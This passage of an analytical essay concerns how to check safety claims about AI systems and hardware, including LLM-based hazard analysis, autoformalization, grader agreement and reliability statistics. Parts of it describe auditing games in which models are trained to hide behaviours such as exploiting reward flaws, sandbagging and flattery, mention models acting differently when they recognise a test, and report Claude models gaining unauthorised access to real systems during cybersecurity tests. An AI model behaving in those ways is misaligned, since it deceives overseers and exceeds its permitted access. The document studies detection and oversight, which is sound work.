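Studies of hazard analysis have the same difficulty. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the control actions that could cause those hazards. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested language models on real analyses by engineers and researchers and report that the models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy.

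*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) found much less consistency. Models from five vendors each analysed three hardware systems, and their thoroughness varied more than threefold. In a separate check with GPT-4o as an independent judge, kappa was 0.39 over 270 judgements, and GPT-4o's absolute counts differed from the study's.

The paper also has an example of coverage that looks better than it is. Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the hazard-analysis system itself and identified 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. Each unsafe control action had a hazard, a safety constraint and a way to verify that constraint. But an ordinary program had created the 156 slots and given each one a constraint, so the chain was complete by construction, as the paper acknowledges. A missing hazard would leave no gap in the table. The model also marked none of the slots as "not applicable", which is a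 little suspicious.

Language models can also review safety arguments. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave four models formal rules for reviewing safety and other assurance arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but none of these scores measures how many known flaws a model found. They also report that the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to help, and conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

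People are not a perfect standard either. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) describes how hard people find the task and asks, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" Bloomfield expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI will one day have to justify not using it. Graydon and Lehman agree that AI should be compared with the alternatives, but add that one alternative is a person with a good checklist of defeaters. They also note that supervising a model differs from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it.

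### Audits with a known answer

One way to avoid disagreement between judges is to decide the right answer in advance. In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find out what it is. Like the fault in a mutant, the planted behaviour tests whether a check can find a problem that is known to be there.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly trying to exploit flaws in its reward. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough.

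People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. Its 56 target models combine 14 behaviours with four methods of training, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. The auditor questions a target at length and then submits ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target and set of tools:

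| Auditor's tools | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

Some of the failures resemble vacuous passes. In one case, the target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, presumably because it seldom posed as an Anthropic researcher, which was the trigger. When a tool made the target write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

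The scores measure how often the auditor finds a behaviour, but they do not count false alarms. The auditor can make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the auditor is never tested on an unmodified model, where it should report nothing. A high detection rate can come with many false alarms, as it did in HierSVA's test on buggy designs.

False leads were also a problem in AuditBench. One tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but targets then often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. But a guess that does not match the planted behaviour may still be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks.

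It is unclear how closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find, because they trained each one in deliberately, and such narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model. A behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. But they also trained the target models not to confess, so a natural flaw that nobody has tried to hide might be easier to find.

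The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the targets were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training against confessing. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Nobody knows which group is closer to a naturally misaligned model, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often an audit would find a real problem. A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably do better on both groups.

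For the data-deletion claim, planted faults could test whoever writes the safety report. A tester would prepare several copies of the agent, some unmodified and some with a fault, such as not asking for confirmation when the user is an administrator. The writer would make a safety claim about each copy without knowing which ones had faults. A false claim that a faulty copy always asks for confirmation would count as a missed fault, and a false report of a violation in an unmodified copy would count as a false alarm.

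As with mutants, though, the test covers only faults that someone thought to plant. If every planted fault involves a delete command, a good score is no evidence that the author would notice an agent destroying the same data by overwriting it.

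## Can a natural-language specification be turned into a reliable reference?

Whether an agent that overwrites production data has "deleted" it depends on what the word was meant to cover. Somebody has to settle such questions before a specification can serve as a reference, and they arise even for the arbiter. Its specification requires it to grant every request within three cycles. For client 0, that sentence has at least four readings:

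| Reading | Assertion |
|---|---|
| A. Each cycle with the wire high is a request, and the grant comes one to three cycles later | `req[0] \|-> ##[1:3] gnt[0]` |
| B. As A, but the request's own cycle is the first of the three | `req[0] \|-> ##[0:2] gnt[0]` |
| C. As A, but a wire that stays high is a single request | `$rose(req[0]) \|-> ##[1:3] gnt[0]` |
| D. As A, but a request lapses if the client withdraws it | `req[0] \|-> ##[1:3] (gnt[0] \|\| !req[0])` |

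A checker can compare these readings without a design. For each pair, the solver looks for a trace that satisfies one assertion and violates the other. Three traces are enough to separate all six pairs. Client 0's wires are 0 wherever the table doesn't mention them:

| Trace for client 0 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in cycle 1, grant in cycle 4 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
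| Request in cycles 1 and 2, grant in cycle 2 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Request in cycle 1, no grant | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The solver can't determine which column matches the intent, because none of the formulas contains that intent. The specification's owner can choose a column by marking each trace as allowed or forbidden. If the owner allows the first and third traces but forbids the second, none of the four readings is right and somebody has to write a fifth.

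A ruling on a related question can also help. If clients must keep requesting until they get a grant (`m_hold_0`), A and D become equivalent, because a client that has waited three cycles without a grant can't have withdrawn its request.

A designer may not need to know which reading is correct, because an arbiter that always answers one or two cycles after a request satisfies all four. The original RTL does this when clients obey `m_hold_0`. But a grader can't simply adopt the strictest reading, because it would fail an arbiter that takes three cycles, which reading A allows.

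### Four defects in a prose specification

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe an Amazon service that turns a company's written policies into logical rules and uses them to check a chatbot's answers. One of their test cases, Ryanair's refund policy, provides the first three examples below:

| Defect | Example | What a grader can do |
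|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: several definite meanings | A refund is possible after a five-hour delay, but perhaps only for passengers who did not travel | Write out the readings and accept any of them, or ask the owner |
| Silence: no rule for the case | A death occurs on the day of travel, not before it | Give no verdict and report the gap |
| Contradiction: rules that conflict | Passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but passengers whom the airline refuses to board do | Give no verdict where the rules overlap until the owner ranks them |
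| Vagueness: no sharp boundary | "Harmful" | Apply a definition that the owner accepts, or collect several judgements and report how much they differ |

*FOL-Proof* (2026) handles ambiguity by treating each sentence as having a set of admissible readings. The tool certifies a formula if it is equivalent to one of the readings the tool has derived. Otherwise, it reports no match or abstains. Such a tool could accept any of the four arbiter assertions, but only if its list of readings is right. If the list included an inadmissible reading, the tool could certify a wrong formula.

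Imperial and Zheng's SpecAlign system describes each assertion in prose and asks a language model whether the specification entails the description, contradicts it or does neither. An assertion that forbids grants without requests would fall into the last class because the specification doesn't address it, so a grader would have no basis for marking it right or wrong.

A solver can miss a contradiction if it only checks whether all the rules can be true together. The two refund rules pass that check because they conflict only when someone is refused boarding on a flight that operates. Amazon's tool exposed the conflict when someone asked about a passenger in that situation.

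A tool can also flag a requirement that engineers have good reason to keep. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, formalised 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine. One requirement covers what happens when the pressure in the returning blood line falls below a limit, and another requires the pressure to stay well above that limit. The solver assumes the second requirement holds, so the first can never apply and the tool flags the first as redundant. An engineer may well want both, because the machine needs a rule for what to do if the pressure drops anyway. Hall and Eiers therefore treat the flag as a prompt for review.

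Vagueness is the hardest of the four to handle formally. The solver could compare readings of "within three cycles" because each reading is a formula, but nobody can list all the readings of "harmful". An owner can replace the word with a list of forbidden outcomes that graders can apply consistently, but someone still has to judge whether the list covers everything the owner would call harmful.

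### Chip specifications are prose too

The arbiter's problems are common in real hardware documents. Zheng and colleagues describe requirements spread across prose, tables, diagrams and timing descriptions, often with gaps. Wu and colleagues rewrote the specifications for their benchmark in a structured form that includes a section for details that remove ambiguity. For three memory-card controllers, the rewriting cut the average length from about 73,000 tokens (word fragments) to 5,500. Models tested on the benchmark therefore start from a text that someone has already clarified.

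Still, a chip engineer interpreting a specification has several advantages over someone interpreting a safety claim. The signals have names and definite values, and the clock determines what "next" means. Timing diagrams show some of the permitted behaviour cycle by cycle, and the specification usually has an owner who can decide which interpretation is correct.

These differences are a matter of degree. A safety team can tie "deletes" to a list of database commands, use timestamps to check whether the confirmation came first, and name someone to decide whether a backup is production data. The team will probably still have more open questions than the chip engineer.

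### Four ways to check a translation

Suppose a language model has translated a sentence into a formula and there is no reference formula to compare it with. Researchers have tried four kinds of check:

| Check | Procedure | A wrong translation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Several translations | Translate the sentence repeatedly and test the formulas for equivalence | They all contain the same mistake |
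| Back-translation | Turn the formula into prose and back into a formula, then compare the two formulas | The new prose preserves the mistake |
| Examples | Show a person situations that the formula allows or forbids | No example involves the mistake, or the person overlooks it |
| Timing diagrams | Test the formula against the diagrams in the specification | The diagrams do not show the relevant case |

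Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 dialysis requirements into a formula five times, and for 12 of them the formulas were not all equivalent. In their example, the requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the solver shows that the translations differ on whether exactly 33 and 40 are acceptable. The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until its translations agreed. Agreement shows that the new wording is clearer, but the model may have made the wrong choice about the endpoints, so a person still has to review the result.

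Choosing the most common translation of a rule is risky. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) translated 64 rules for configuring Amazon's cloud services into formulas. The translations disagreed for 20 rules, and in 5 of those the most common formula was too weak and would have allowed a violation.

One rule requires every method (a type of request) in a web interface to have logging enabled. The most common translation, produced 4 times out of 10, was "if there are any methods, all of them have logging". A configuration with no methods passes this vacuously, although Amazon's experts count it as a violation. Three other translations had the intended meaning, which is that there must be at least one method and all methods must have logging.

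Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the formulas from strict to loose. Their program starts with the strictest and asks a language model whether the additional situations that the next formula allows would still satisfy the rule. It stops when the model answers no. For the arbiter, moving from `##[1:2]` to `##[1:3]` only requires the model to judge whether a grant in the third cycle is acceptable. The method chose a safe formula in all 20 disputed cases, and its choice matched the expert's in 18. When the same model judged each formula separately, the result was unsafe in 5 cases, and in 6 others the model rejected every formula.

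The method sometimes fails. In a larger test with 152 disputed statements, the researchers found three formulas that were too weak because the model had wrongly accepted a step. There may be more, because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

"Safe" here means strict enough to enforce. Acar and Goldweber point out that an assumption needs the opposite guarantee, that it is no stronger than the rule. Engineers designing a neighbouring block that relies on the arbiter should assume only what holds under every plausible reading of the rule.

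Amazon's policy service uses agreement to decide when to give no verdict. It makes three translations of each question and answer, and by default it approves an answer only if all three agree and the policy's rules entail the conclusion. If they disagree, it reports an ambiguous translation and gives a situation in which two of them differ. An and colleagues ran 563 test cases three times each, using policy rules that no person had corrected:

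| Result | Three translations must agree | One translation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) |
| Other answers wrongly approved | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 27 of 558 (4.8%) |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| "Soundness" | 99.4% | 98.4% |

An and colleagues define soundness, the 99.4% figure, as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. A user who sees an approval would care more that 5.6% of approvals, or about one in 18, were wrong. The service also failed to approve 85% of the valid answers. That may be acceptable where a wrong approval would do serious harm, since a person can handle the answers the service doesn't approve, but it leaves most of the work to that person.

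*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested back-translation on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules came back as an equivalent formula. A repair step that looked for the faulty translation and redid it raised this to 79–86%. The rate rose to 91–95% when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures. *EquivSVA* (2026) mentions earlier work that applied a similar check to hardware assertions.

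One of the paper's authors then judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the check's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the law. But so were 8 of the 11 that had failed, presumably because a later translation introduced the error. The sample is small, but it suggests that a failure is weak evidence against the original formula.

This check is also poorly suited to finding ambiguity. If a model chooses reading B for the arbiter, the back-translation will be something like "client 0 gets a grant in the same cycle or one of the next two". That sentence is unambiguous, so the next translation reproduces B and the check passes, just as it would if the model had chosen A.

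The owner who marks the arbiter's three traces is using this method. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested a related idea on rules about who may access cloud data. Its tool works out which requests a formal policy allows and gives reviewers a short, readable description of them. In a user study, the descriptions raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

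Amazon's service likewise generates test cases and lets experts correct its rules. For the Ryanair policy, several hours of corrections raised the share of valid answers it approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. That test had only 62 questions, and the experts had run some of them while making corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

**Timing diagrams.** Shih, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FLAG*, generate assertions for communication protocols, the rules by which parts of a chip exchange data. They start with a typical sentence: "DATA must remain stable when VALID is asserted and READY is LOW." A model may translate it like this:

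```systemverilog
(VALID && !READY) |-> $stable(DATA)
```

`$stable` compares a signal with its value in the previous cycle, so the first version forbids new data from arriving in the cycle when `VALID` goes high. The sentence means that the data must not change in the following cycle, which requires `##1 $stable(DATA)`. A diagram in which `VALID` and new data appear together, before `READY` goes high, rules out the first version.

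FLAG fills in templates to create hundreds or thousands of candidate assertions, and a solver discards those that conflict with a diagram, leaving 5% to 22%. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, then selects the ones that match the text. For five of the six protocols, its selections covered 53 of the 58 assertions that Shih and colleagues had written by hand. Of the 84 it selected, 6 were incorrect and 3 were "unsure", meaning plausible but absent from the specification.

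For the sixth and most complex protocol, PCI, the selections covered only 6 of 27 rules. Some of the rules were not in the text, and the model missed others that it could have derived by combining several sentences.

A diagram gives a clear example of permitted behaviour but doesn't show all of it. One specification allows an acknowledgement at any time, yet o1 chose an assertion that allows it only during a request, and none of the diagrams contradicted that assertion. FLAG also discards any candidate assertion whose trigger never occurs in a diagram. This avoids vacuous passes but also removes correct rules about situations the diagrams don't show.

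### When translators agree on the wrong reading

Agreement between translators is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. If three translators each misread 10% of sentences independently, all three will misread the same sentence about once in 1,000. But if a common cause makes them all misread the same 5% of sentences, the error rate among unanimous translations will stay near 5% however many translators there are.

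Language models have many common causes of error. They learn from similar text, so they tend to share conventions about what a phrase usually means. Shih and colleagues found the mistake with `$stable`, which is easy to make because of the English word "stable", in two earlier systems. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists other typical errors, such as assuming the common case or forgetting part of a sentence. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that if the first translation drops a condition, the back-translation will omit it too, so the two formulas will match.

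Acar and Goldweber used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the formulas, judge the steps and audit the results, and they acknowledge that the model could misread a statement the same way each time. They report accuracy only for the 20 rules on which the translations disagreed. If the model misread any of the other 44 rules the same way each time, the translations would still have matched, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

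Agreement between translations also depends on the prompt. In the first test, 31% of the rules produced non-equivalent formulas. The figure rose to 86% in the larger test, where the prompt asked for ten distinct formulas. Some of that increase must be artificial, since the model was told to produce different formulas and had less background information. But it also shows that a model can produce equivalent translations without having considered the alternatives.

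Using models from different developers and prompting for alternative interpretations should both help, but neither replaces the owner. In the Amazon test, requiring all three translations to agree still left ten wrong approvals, although errors in the policy rules may have caused some of them.

### Do graders agree about AI behaviour?

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an AI agent's instructions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. These rules control what the agent may do. Their terms come from the definitions of the agent's tools, much as a hardware property refers to a circuit's named signals. But the system relies on a second language model to judge whether the rules reflect the spirit of the instructions, and that model may misread the instructions in the same way as the model that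 wrote the rules.

Broader specifications of AI behaviour are mostly prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes principles such as assuming that users have good intentions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, Thinking Machines and elsewhere, tested how consistently graders could apply it. The researchers generated requests that set two values against each other and collected responses from five OpenAI models. Three graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were given the full specification and labelled each response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. One of the graders, o3, was also one of the five models that wrote the responses.

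Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 67.5% for Claude and o3 to 76.8% for Gemini and o3. Claude and o3 would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, given how often each flagged responses. Kappa for all three graders was 0.42, which indicates moderate agreement.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 judged the response compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude judged it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. The specification requires factual accuracy, but the graders disagreed about whether an omission can violate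 it.

The study also found other defects listed in the table above. The rule to assume good intentions can conflict with the rule restricting dangerous information, so a model may break one by answering and the other by refusing. The phrase "an objective point of view" is vague when the question is whether a company should charge less in poorer regions. In another case, every model refused to explain how to build a weapon, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The graders passed all the responses because the specification isn't detailed enough to rank them.

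No response can satisfy rules that conflict, so contradictions in a specification should be most visible where every response fails. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where their responses differed widely. A shared fault in the models could also explain some of these failures, so each failure needs the same kind of diagnosis as a hardware counterexample.

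These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. The graders are more than a year old, and newer models may agree more often. But higher agreement could mean that the models share an interpretation OpenAI never intended.

Worked examples can make a behaviour specification clearer, much as timing diagrams do for a chip. In one example from OpenAI's specification, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues consider this inconsistent with the tobacco example. Someone could reply that a business plan makes no false claims about medicine. The example settles the tobacco case, but OpenAI would have to decide which other requests it covers.

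## What does a failed search for counterexamples show about a system with no complete model?

Suppose the owner of the data-deletion claim has defined "deletion" and "confirmation" clearly enough that anyone who reads a trial's log can tell whether the agent broke the rule. If testers then run 1,000 trials and find no unconfirmed deletion, the agent could still delete data without asking in the next trial.

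A property checker can prove that no counterexample exists, because a circuit's RTL defines a finite set of states and every step between them. If a 32-bit adder gives the wrong sum for just one of its 2⁶⁴ input pairs, a tester trying a billion pairs per second could need 585 years to find it, while a checker can find it by solving a formula. Even a bounded proof covers every run up to a set number of clock cycles. Nobody has a comparable description of an AI agent and its users, or of a chemical plant and its surroundings, so testers usually have to sample.

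### How much a clean series of trials shows

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

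| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one such series in 20 would be clean. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

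The first two rows apply to the fictional safety report, which cited 200 clean trials although only six gave the agent a reason to delete anything. For tasks that give it such a reason, the report supports a limit of 39%, not the 1.5% that 200 relevant trials would support.

Even 0.3% may be too high. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 such tasks a day would fail at about 300 of them.

Testers can learn more from their trials if they know which tasks are dangerous. Suppose 1% of real tasks give the agent a reason to delete production data, and it never deletes any in the other 99%. A thousand clean trials drawn from the dangerous 1% would give an upper limit of about 0.003% on the overall deletion rate. But this limit depends on the assumption about the other 99%, which the trials did not test. Tasks that testers invent to tempt the agent may expose more failures, but a clean result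 on them gives no overall rate unless the testers know how often such tasks occur in real use.

### Why the limit can be wrong for AI systems

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that somebody recognises every failure.

Testers often violate the first assumption by running a few tasks many times. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 tasks run 50 times each, and the task largely determines whether the agent fails, the evidence is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000. For 20 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%.

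The second assumption is hard to meet even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. An agent's environment changes whenever it gets a new tool or a new kind of user. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, so one who finds a one-in-a-billion input that makes the agent delete data can send it every day.

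A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's own models, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If an agent asks for confirmation only when it suspects a test, running more tests of the same kind will not expose the problem.

Failures can also go unrecognised. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and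 had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

By the same calculation, finding all four incidents gives a 95% lower limit of only 0.05^(1/4), or 47%, for the share of such incidents that the scan can detect. Even that limit is generous, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it ran the scan. If a search detects only a share *d* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*d*·*n*), so a share of 47% would roughly double the upper limit.

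### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need failure rates far below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

For a system that runs continuously at a constant failure rate, the upper limit on that rate after *t* hours without a failure is about 3/*t* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

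Repairing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs improve reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long period without failures. Retraining a language model raises the same problem, since it can cause unintended changes in behaviour.

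In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a follow-up written about 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubts about such tests concern the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is correct. Tests of AI agents often use another language model as the oracle, which makes doubts about the oracle more serious.

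*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What a complete proof is about

A proof avoids the sampling problem, but only within a model. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, used this example in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and both depend on somebody's model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, the program can be provably correct and still raise the false alarm.

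In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proof cannot guarantee what a running program will do. He reasoned that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and only observation can show how it behaves.

Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal. They agreed that nobody can prove with certainty what a physical device will do, but denied that this makes verification worthless. The logician Jon Barwise compared program proofs to other applied mathematics, where a theorem describes a model, and whether that model fits reality is a separate question.

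Barwise's comparison helps explain why proofs are so useful for chips. Engineers design the transistors to behave like the 0s and 1s in the model, and factories test the finished chips, but nobody designs an agent's users to match a model. Even for conventional software, it is hard to say how much the gap between model and reality matters because, as Littlewood and Strigini complain, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

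In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who studied software requirements, proposed a scheme that makes the missing facts explicit:

```text
S, K ⊢ R
```

R is the requirement, meaning what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification of what the machine must do, and K is knowledge about the world. The formula means that R follows from S and K together.

| | Arbiter | Agent |
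|---|---|---|
| R | Two clients never drive the bus at once | No production data disappears without a user's agreement |
| S | The arbiter never gives two grants at once | The deletion tool runs only after a confirmation |
| K | A client drives the bus only while it holds a grant | The agent has no other way to destroy data, and a confirmation means that a user understood and agreed |

Proving that the arbiter satisfies S provides no evidence for K. Engineers can often prove the arbiter's K by checking the clients' RTL, but no program can prove that a user understood a question.

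Jackson illustrated the danger with a simplified account of an airliner's software, which allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning. The designers assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. In Warsaw in 1993, a plane landed on a wet runway and its wheels slid on the water instead of turning. The software followed its specification, braking came too late, and the plane overran the runway.

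### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems some of what chips already have. Each system would come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system can affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model

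The guarantee could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The world model can be incomplete as long as it covers every effect relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should allow too much behaviour rather than too little. As with simplified hardware models, extra behaviour can cause false alarms but can't hide a violation.

An engineer could treat the agent as a source of arbitrary commands and prove that the deletion tool refuses any unconfirmed command. This proof would need no model of the neural network, so it seems feasible with existing methods. Proving that the agent can't trick a user into confirming would be much harder, because the world model would have to include the user.

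A guarantee also has to allow for the possibility that the world model is wrong:

```text
P(violation) ≤ P(violation, if the world model is right)
               + P(the world model is wrong)
```

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of failure within its model of the system is below one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the upper bound on the system's total chance of failure is still about 1%.

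Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal safety guarantees cannot be obtained for the threats that matter most. Proofs apply to symbolic descriptions, and many of these threats involve systems too complex to model, such as the human body's response to a new pathogen. Even with the right equations, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles soon enough.

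A cautious specification can sometimes avoid the need for prediction. A machine that makes DNA could accept only sequences on an approved list, so nobody would have to model what other sequences do. But experts would still have to judge which sequences belong on the list, and a short list would block much legitimate research. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest where the system has to act freely in a setting that nobody can model well.

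Models have become much better at writing proofs since 2024, as the newer results on the CLEVER benchmark showed. But about half of that benchmark's hidden specifications were wrong, so what the models prove still needs checking.

Anthropic's four incidents show that a world model can be wrong for mundane reasons. The testers had told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but according to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A proof that Claude could reach only simulated machines would have described a network that did not exist. This supports Dickson's point that proofs are not about the world itself. But an internet connection is much easier to test for than a body's response to a pathogen, and a written list of assumptions would have given someone a reason to check.

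### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most capable AI models currently have to argue for safety without a complete proof or a representative sample of future use. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argues in prose that catastrophic risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, is low. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely".

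The second of these has four supporting claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable under the same independence assumption, that they don't share a weakness. For instance, if models can recognise tests, the evidence from earlier models and the assessment of the current ones could both be misleading.

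Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

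A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the evidence offered for it, if other evidence supports the conclusion. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim relied partly on a survey that METR considered weak evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields.

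The doubt about Anthropic's methods is particularly serious because, if they would have produced much the same report about a more dangerous model, the report is weak evidence that this one is safe. An argument from limited capabilities has less of this problem, since outsiders can test what a model can do, although a model might hide some abilities. That argument gets weaker as models improve, so someone has to repeat the tests for each new model.

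Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

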